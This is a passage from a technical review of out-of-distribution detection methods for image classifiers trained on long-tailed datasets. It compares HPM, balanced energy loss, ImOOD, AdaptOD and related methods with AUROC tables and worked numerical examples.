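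The other cause is that rare classes have too few images to estimate a covariance matrix. An estimate from $n$ images covers at most $n-1$ independent directions. The smallest class in CIFAR100-LT has five images, so its estimate covers at most four of the 512 feature directions. The matrix cannot be inverted unless the user adds something to it, and the distance in the other 508 directions then depends entirely on that addition.

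### The repaired distance

Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM), the detector proposed by Peng and colleagues, addresses both problems. It first divides each feature vector by its length, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, so that only its direction counts. It then calculates a separate average for each class but a single covariance matrix for all of them:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-K} \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top + \lambda I$$

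Here $N$ is the number of training images, $K$ is the number of classes and $\mu_c$ is the average of the normalised features in class $c$. The last term adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction, so the matrix always has an inverse. The estimate for a rare class now also uses the variation in all the other classes.

Testing the two changes separately on the networks trained with a log-prior adjustment gave these AUROCs:

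| Distance | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, covariance per class | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Original features, shared covariance | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| Normalised features, covariance per class | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| Normalised features, shared covariance (HPM) | 85.7% | 78.4% |

Normalising the features accounts for most of the improvement. Sharing the covariance helps little by itself but adds another six to eight points after normalisation.

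HPM still depends more on common classes than on rare ones. Every training image has equal weight in the shared covariance, so airplanes contribute 40% of it on CIFAR10-LT. If trucks vary differently, the distance will not accurately measure how unusual a new truck is. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the class averages are less reliable for classes with few images.

### HPM compared with the energy score and the MSP

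On the same network trained with a log-prior adjustment, HPM slightly beats the energy score on CIFAR10-LT, with an AUROC of 85.67% against 85.06%. Its lead is larger on CIFAR100-LT, where AUROC rises from 73.44% to 78.35% and FPR95 falls from 67.6% to 56.9%. Both results depend on training with the adjustment, so they don't show how much HPM would help a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

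Across all the networks that Peng and colleagues tested, HPM had a higher AUROC than both the MSP and the energy score on 6 of the 11 for CIFAR10-LT and 8 of the 11 for CIFAR100-LT. These are some of the results, including for AdaptOD, a method that adapts its estimate of the outlier distribution:

| Dataset | Training method | MSP | Energy | HPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | DARL | 83.78% | 77.20% | 88.72% |
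| CIFAR10-LT | PATT, no outliers | 87.47% | 90.17% | 86.78% |
| CIFAR10-LT | PATT, with outliers | 86.25% | 81.78% | 85.20% |
| CIFAR10-LT | COCL, no outliers | 74.15% | 76.38% | 70.58% |
| CIFAR100-LT | PATT, no outliers | 79.75% | 80.29% | 82.61% |
| CIFAR100-LT | AdaptOD, with outliers | 59.85% | 67.22% | 51.42% |

On CIFAR100-LT, HPM ranked first on all seven networks trained without real outliers, but on only one of the four trained with them. Outlier training changes the logits directly, which may explain why a score based on the logits often works better on those four networks.

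PATT also has its own feature-level correction, described in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). PATT derives weights from the training set and uses them to adjust the features of each new image. This step happens after training, but PATT applies it to a network trained specifically for long-tailed OOD detection.

HPM was less successful on ImageNet-100-LT, where the OOD images come from other ImageNet classes, than on the CIFAR sets. It raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 52.9% to 63.5% on the network trained with only a log-prior adjustment, and it reached 88.3% with PASCL's training. The comparison doesn't include the energy score or the MSP, so we can't tell whether either would have done better than HPM on the first network.

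## Does training for imbalance restore detection?

Improving a classifier's accuracy on rare classes does little for its OOD detection. Wang and colleagues tested this by combining outlier exposure with three standard remedies for long-tailed data. Reweighting gives images from rare classes more influence on the loss, weight normalisation evens out the lengths of the final layer's weight vectors, and logit adjustment offsets the class priors. These are the results for a ResNet-18:

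| Added to outlier exposure | CIFAR10-LT AUROC | CIFAR10-LT accuracy | CIFAR100-LT AUROC | CIFAR100-LT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.92% | 73.30% | 72.62% | 39.33% |
| Reweighting | 89.34% | 70.35% | 72.07% | 39.42% |
| Weight normalisation | 89.58% | 73.33% | 72.71% | 40.87% |
| Logit adjustment | 89.46% | 73.93% | 72.56% | 42.06% |

No remedy changes the AUROC by more than 0.6 points. CIFAR10-LT is a weak test, because the remedies barely improved accuracy there either. CIFAR100-LT is more informative, because logit adjustment raised accuracy by 2.7 points there without changing the AUROC.

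*VMF-GOS* shows the same thing on a larger scale. Peng and colleagues' training method raised accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 38.6% to 50.7%, but the AUROC of the energy score fell from 71.5% to 70.3%. Accuracy depends only on which known class has the highest logit. Raising the truck logit can correct the prediction for a truck that the network mistook for an automobile, but it also raises the score of unfamiliar images that look a bit like trucks.

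Other methods therefore train the detection score itself. The gap between the original energy loss's results on balanced and long-tailed data shows how much they would have to recover. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary classifiers with this loss, the AUROC was 96.8% on CIFAR-10 but 91.9% on CIFAR10-LT, and 85.8% on CIFAR-100 but 76.4% on CIFAR100-LT. Part of each gap comes from the smaller size of the long-tailed training set, which changing the loss cannot fix.

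### The balanced energy loss

The original energy loss uses the same margin for all outliers. Choi and colleagues push harder on outliers that resemble classes to which the classifier assigns many outliers. They first run the ordinary classifier on 300,000 outlier images and record the share $q_k$ that it labels as class $k$. Then they compute, for each outlier,

$$Z(x) = \sum_k p_k \, \frac{q_k^{\gamma}}{\sum_j q_j^{\gamma}}$$

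where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the classes differ. With $\gamma = 0$, $Z$ is $1/K$ for every image. The shares $q_k$ describe the outliers, so they need not match the class priors of the training set.

$Z$ appears twice in the loss, as a weight and as an addition to the margin:

$$L = \underset{\text{ID}}{\text{mean}}\, \max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}}\, Z(x) \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x) - E(x))^2$$

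The published formula has the opposite sign inside the second maximum. That would penalise outliers for having high energy, so it must be a mistake. The version above matches the paper's description.

On CIFAR10-LT, the settings are $\alpha = 10$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. Suppose two outliers both have an energy of −7, and the classifier confidently labels one "airplane" and the other "truck". The original loss gives each a penalty of 2² = 4. If $Z$ is 0.3 for the first outlier, its margin becomes −2 and its penalty becomes 0.3 × 5² = 7.5. If $Z$ is 0.02 for the second, its margin becomes −4.8 and its penalty becomes 0.02 × 2.2² ≈ 0.1.

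The loss term for ID images stays the same, so real trucks benefit only indirectly. Training raises the energy of truck-like outliers less, which makes it easier for images with truck-like features to keep a low energy. It raises the energy of airplane-like outliers more, but airplanes have enough training images to still keep a low energy.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six OOD sets:

| Training | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
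|---|---|---|
| Energy loss, from scratch | 89.31% | 71.10% |
| Energy loss, fine-tuning | 91.92% | 76.40% |
| Balanced energy loss, fine-tuning | 92.56% | 77.75% |

Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier instead of training from scratch accounts for most of the improvement. The balancing adds 0.6 and 1.4 points, or about 14% of the gap between long-tailed and balanced training data. Outlier exposure does worse with fine-tuning, reaching 85.0% on CIFAR10-LT compared with 89.8% from scratch. A comparison between losses can therefore depend more on the training schedule than on the losses.

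The direction of the correction matters. When Choi and colleagues reversed the balancing with $\gamma = -0.75$, which pushes hardest on outliers that resemble rarely predicted classes, the AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell to 90.8% and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.2%. The best value was $\gamma = 0.75$, but they compared values on the same six test sets they used for the final result, which makes that result slightly optimistic. The balanced loss doesn't always help. With CIFAR100-LT as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it lowered the AUROC from 61.2% to 59.4%.

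### The ImOOD loss

The loss proposed by Liu and colleagues, called ImOOD, also changes how hard training pushes, but it applies to ID images as well as outliers. It uses their factor $\beta(x)$, which is typically large for images that the classifier assigns to rare classes and small for those it assigns to common ones. The detector outputs a number $g(x)$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns it into the probability that the image is ID. During training, the usual binary cross-entropy loss receives a shifted value:

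$$g(x) - \Delta(x), \qquad \Delta(x) = \log\left[(\beta(x) - 1)\,e^{g(x)} + \beta(x)\right]$$

This is the same as dividing the ID probability by $\beta(x)$ before computing the loss. Here is what happens to two images that the detector currently gives an ID probability of 0.5:

| Image | β | Probability used in the loss | Ordinary loss | ImOOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (ID) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
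| Outlier resembling an airplane | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

Both losses increase, so training pushes the truck's score up and the outlier's score down more strongly than before. For a real airplane, a $\beta$ below 1 would reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues prevent this by setting negative shifts to zero for ID images and positive shifts to zero for outliers. After training, they discard $\beta$ and use $g(x)$ alone.

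Dividing the ID probability by $\beta$ can give a value above 1, which leaves the logarithm undefined. For example, an ID probability of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.4 give 1.25. Multiplying the odds by $\beta$ would avoid this, because it would only add $\log \beta(x)$ to the log-odds.

To apply the loss to the energy score, Liu and colleagues add a small layer that converts the score into $g(x)$. They did the same for other detectors on CIFAR10-LT, all trained with outliers:

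| Detector | AUROC without ImOOD | AUROC with ImOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, outlier exposure | 89.91% | 91.52% |
| Energy | 90.27% | 91.41% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.26% | 89.30% |
| Separate ID/outlier output | 90.06% | 92.23% |

For the last detector, learning one correction per class gave an AUROC of 92.04%, so corrections for individual images add only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues also fitted a curve to the learned class corrections and applied it to another network that was already trained. This raised that network's AUROC from 90.06% to 90.86%, over a third of the full gain, without retraining.

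The largest improvement was on ImageNet-LT, where adding ImOOD to PASCL raised the AUROC from 68.0% to 74.7%. But PASCL alone uses the softmax score, while the combination uses a separate ID/outlier output, so some of the gain may come from the change of detector.

### Comparing energies across a batch

A third approach removes the general advantage of common classes before computing the loss. It comes from Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*. Their method, AdaptOD, combines a training loss with an adjustment at test time. The loss divides each exponentiated logit by the total for the same class over all images in the training batch, outliers included:

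$$F_j(x_i) = \frac{e^{z_j(x_i)}}{\sum_{i'} e^{z_j(x_{i'})}}$$

The softmax compares classes within one image, while $F_j$ compares images within one class. If the network adds 5 to the airplane logit of every image, the extra factor cancels. An image's normalised energy is the sum of its shares, $S(x) = \sum_j F_j(x)$. This invented batch has two classes and three images:

| Image | Airplane logit | Truck logit | Negative energy | Airplane share | Truck share | Normalised energy |
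|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 6 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.876 | 0.045 | 0.92 |
| Truck | 1 | 3 | 3.13 | 0.006 | 0.909 | 0.92 |
| Outlier | 4 | 0 | 4.02 | 0.119 | 0.045 | 0.16 |

The ordinary energy score ranks the outlier above the truck. After normalisation, the truck scores as high as the airplane and the outlier scores far below both.

The sample-wise part of the loss pushes every ID image towards an equal share of the total and every outlier towards zero:

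$$L_S = \underset{\text{ID}}{\text{mean}}\, \max\left(0, \frac{K}{n_{\text{in}}} - S(x)\right)^2 + \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}}\, S(x)^2$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of ID images in the batch. The target in the example is 2/2 = 1, so the airplane and the truck have almost the same small penalty.

The class-wise part adds up the shares within each class:

$$L_C = \sum_j \left[(1 - C_j^{\text{in}})^2 + (C_j^{\text{out}})^2\right]$$

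where $C_j^{\text{in}}$ and $C_j^{\text{out}}$ are the combined shares of the ID images and the outliers. They add up to 1, so the two terms are equal and the loss depends only on how much of each class the outliers hold. The truck class counts as much as the airplane class, even in a batch with no trucks.

Replacing the original energy loss with this one raised the AUROC from 91.9% to 92.8% on CIFAR10-LT, from 76.4% to 77.9% on CIFAR100-LT and from 69.4% to 72.0% on ImageNet-LT. Its lead over the balanced energy loss is at most 0.9 points, less than the combined variation between training runs. Its practical advantage is that the margins don't have to be tuned for each dataset.

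### Adjusting the score during testing

The second half of AdaptOD works while the detector is in use. It keeps a running average $P_j$ of $e^{z_j}$ over the images it has flagged as OOD, starting from the average for the training outliers. The score is then

$$S(x) = \sum_j \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + P_j}$$

If unfamiliar images tend to produce high airplane logits, $P_{\text{airplane}}$ is large and the airplane term counts for less.

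An image enters the average if its $\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is more than three standard deviations below the mean for ID training images. As printed, this rule could easily select no images, because the sum is always positive and the threshold is negative whenever the standard deviation exceeds a third of the mean. If the negative energies were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.33 in those energies would make the threshold negative. The experiments may therefore have used a different scale.

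The adjustment raised the AUROC by another 1.9 points on CIFAR10-LT, 4.0 on CIFAR100-LT and 2.3 on ImageNet-LT. It had a much larger effect on a network trained with neither the original energy loss nor the new one, raising the AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 80.3% to 92.6%. This was higher than fine-tuning with the original energy loss achieved, even though the adjustment does not change the weights. The 80.3% starting point is uncertain, however, because the conference version of the paper by Choi and colleagues gives only 75.9% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier.

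However, results with this adjustment aren't comparable with the others because each image's score depends on the images tested before it. Miao and colleagues report results for each OOD set separately, so the average may have adapted to only one kind of OOD image in each test. A deployed system might receive many kinds, or very few OOD inputs. Trucks that the detector wrongly flags would also enter the average and make the detector more likely to flag later trucks.

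### Separating rare classes from outliers

Several methods reshape the features instead of correcting the energy. PASCL adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of images from the same rare class and pushes them away from outliers and other rare classes. It doesn't pull outliers towards each other, since they show unrelated things. Wang and colleagues found that the loss worked better when it left out the common classes. On CIFAR10-LT, applying it to the rarer half of the classes gave an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 89.7% for all classes and 89.5% for outlier exposure alone.

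PASCL then trains a second final layer, with its own normalisation layers, only for classification. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on tail classes rose from 20.9% to 36.3%, while detection AUROC rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. Detection doesn't use these added layers, so they can't improve it.

EAT and COCL give the network somewhere to put unfamiliar images. EAT adds several outlier classes and pastes rare-class images onto outlier backgrounds, so that the network learns to rely on the object. COCL adds a single outlier class and trains the features to keep outliers apart from both common and rare classes. Miao and colleagues list these AUROCs:

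| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.76% | 73.52% | 68.33% |
| PASCL | 90.99% | 73.32% | 68.00% |
| Energy loss | 91.92% | 76.40% | 69.43% |
| Balanced energy loss | 92.56% | 77.75% | 71.16% |
| EAT | 92.87% | 75.45% | 69.84% |
| COCL | 93.28% | 78.25% | 71.85% |
| AdaptOD, training loss only | 92.77% | 77.92% | 72.04% |
| AdaptOD, with test-time adjustment | 94.69% | 81.93% | 74.32% |

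Without the test-time adjustment, no method beats the original energy loss by more than 2.6 points on any dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original loss did far better with balanced training data than any of these methods, including AdaptOD, did with long-tailed data.

Numbers from different papers are hard to combine. For COCL on ImageNet-LT, three papers give AUROCs of 69.9%, 71.9% and 73.9%. FPR95 values are even less reliable, because authors copy them from papers that use different conventions. Liu and colleagues list an FPR95 of 73.10% for the balanced energy loss on CIFAR100-LT, but in the original paper that number is the AUPR and the FPR95 is 61.15%.

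### Street scenes

Unlike the datasets above, street scenes are imbalanced to begin with, because roads and buildings cover far more of a picture than traffic signs do. Choi and colleagues tested detectors on networks that assign one of 19 classes to every pixel. The OOD pixels belong to unexpected objects, and the outliers for training are objects pasted in from another dataset. Lost & Found and Static are two parts of the Fishyscapes benchmark:

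| Method | AUROC, Lost & Found | AUPR, Lost & Found | AUROC, Static | AUROC, Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary network | 89.29% | 4.59% | 92.36% | 67.53% |
| Energy score, ordinary network | 93.72% | 16.05% | 95.90% | 73.35% |
| Energy loss | 98.14% | 45.61% | 99.32% | 83.32% |
| Balanced energy loss | 98.42% | 54.58% | 99.43% | 85.50% |

The energy score has a higher AUROC than the MSP on all three sets, but training with outliers helps much more than switching scores. The task is demanding even when the AUROC is high. On Lost & Found, the MSP has an AUROC of 89% but an AUPR below 5%, because the unexpected objects are so small that even a few false alarms per hundred ordinary pixels outnumber the objects' pixels. The results show how the scores perform under natural imbalance, but there is no balanced version of these scenes to show how much the imbalance lowers their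 performance.

### Simpler alternatives

Peng, Chen and Gu question whether complicated training is necessary if the detector is good enough. They train with only a log-prior adjustment, without outliers or a contrastive loss, and use their feature-based detector, HPM, to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

The ablation in *VMF-GOS* suggests that simple training for imbalance isn't enough to restore detection with logit-based scores. A prior-adjusted loss by itself lowered the AUROC from 82.4% to 82.0% on CIFAR10-LT and from 71.5% to 69.4% on CIFAR100-LT. The contrastive loss by itself raised it to 88.4% and 73.6%. The ablation doesn't include HPM, which uses features instead of logits.

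Pre-training is a more promising shortcut. In Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the baselines include networks that learned from a large image collection before fine-tuning on the long-tailed data and outliers. With the plain MSP as the score, they beat the specialised methods:

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
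|---|---|---|---|
| EAT | 92.87% | 75.45% | 69.84% |
| COCL | 93.28% | 78.25% | 69.93% |
| Pre-training, MSP | 94.10% | 79.04% | 72.27% |
| Pre-training and image graph | 97.43% | 85.09% | 74.76% |

This fits the explanation that rare classes suffer from poor features as well as low priors. A network that has already seen many vehicles needs fewer examples of trucks to learn to recognise them. But pre-training also avoids the problem, since the network no longer learns only from long-tailed data. Udayangani and colleagues say they chose the pre-trained models to avoid overlap with the training and test data. However, the CIFAR networks were pre-trained on a reduced-size ImageNet, and one of the OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, is a selection of ImageNet classes.

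The method in the last row links images with similar features in a graph and lets a second network combine information from each image's neighbours. At test time, ID and OOD images share the same graph, so an image's score again depends on the other images being tested. The method also depends on good starting features. Without pre-training, adding the graph lowered the AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 89.8% to 84.3%.

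### The choice of outliers

When the known classes come from CIFAR, most of these methods train on 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, which may not resemble the inputs the detector later receives. Miao and colleagues plotted the average energies of the six OOD sets on a network trained on CIFAR100-LT and found that they differed considerably. After training with the energy loss, the Tiny Images outliers and the house numbers from SVHN still had clearly different energies, so a boundary that suits one set may not suit another.

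Giving AdaptOD the true labels of the test images shows how much it could gain from better adaptation. Its AUROC rises from 81.9% to 83.6% on CIFAR100-LT and from 74.3% to 75.8% on ImageNet-LT, still far from the 100% of a perfect detector.

Training with outliers similar to the test images isn't enough either. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues took the training outliers and the OOD test images from different classes of the same collection, ImageNet-22k. This should favour methods that train with outliers, yet outlier exposure reached only 66.3%. With 1,000 known classes, many unfamiliar objects closely resemble a familiar one.

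Another option is to choose more useful outliers from the same collection. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, use the total probability that the network gives to tail classes to pick equal numbers of outliers that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither. They report that this improves PASCL and COCL on CIFAR100-LT compared with picking outliers at random.

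Their method also lowers the temperature of the contrastive loss as training proceeds, which makes the loss concentrate on the most similar images. For class $c$, the temperature at epoch $e$ of $E$ is

$$\tau_c = \tau\left(1 - \sqrt{e/E}\,\sqrt{\hat n_c}\right)$$

where $\hat n_c$ is the class size divided by the length of the vector of all class sizes. With the class sizes of CIFAR10-LT, the airplane temperature ends up 89% lower and the truck temperature only 9% lower. Feng and colleagues present the change as helping both common and rare classes, but it acts mainly on the common ones.

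*VMF-GOS* does without real outliers and creates artificial ones in the feature space. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and describes the directions within a class by a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. The distribution has a mean direction and a concentration $\kappa$. If $t$ is the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the mean direction, and the features have $d$ dimensions, then for large $\kappa$

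$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. Peng and colleagues place the artificial outliers two to three standard deviations above the mean of $\xi$. With $d = 129$ and $\kappa = 400$, for example, the mean is 128 and the standard deviation 16. A typical image of the class is then about 33 degrees from the mean direction, and the outliers form a ring at 37 to 39 degrees. Every class gets the same number of them, so trucks have as well-populated a boundary as airplanes. The weak point is the estimate of the truck distribution, which rests on 50 images.

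*VMF-GOS* reached an AUROC of 91.7% on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 92.9% for EAT and 91.0% for PASCL. Unlike *VMF-GOS*, both of those methods train on real outliers. On CIFAR100-LT, *VMF-GOS* had the highest average in its comparison, at 77.1%, and EAT had 75.5%. These results also depend on ODIN's small change to each test image. With the energy score alone, the AUROC on CIFAR100-LT was the 70.3% mentioned at the start.

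The average for *VMF-GOS* on CIFAR100-LT depends heavily on one test set, the house numbers in SVHN. Its AUROC is 98.4% there but only 71.1% on Textures and 67.9% on Places365, where ordinary outlier exposure scores much higher. On the other five sets besides SVHN, it averages 72.8% and EAT averages 73.9%.
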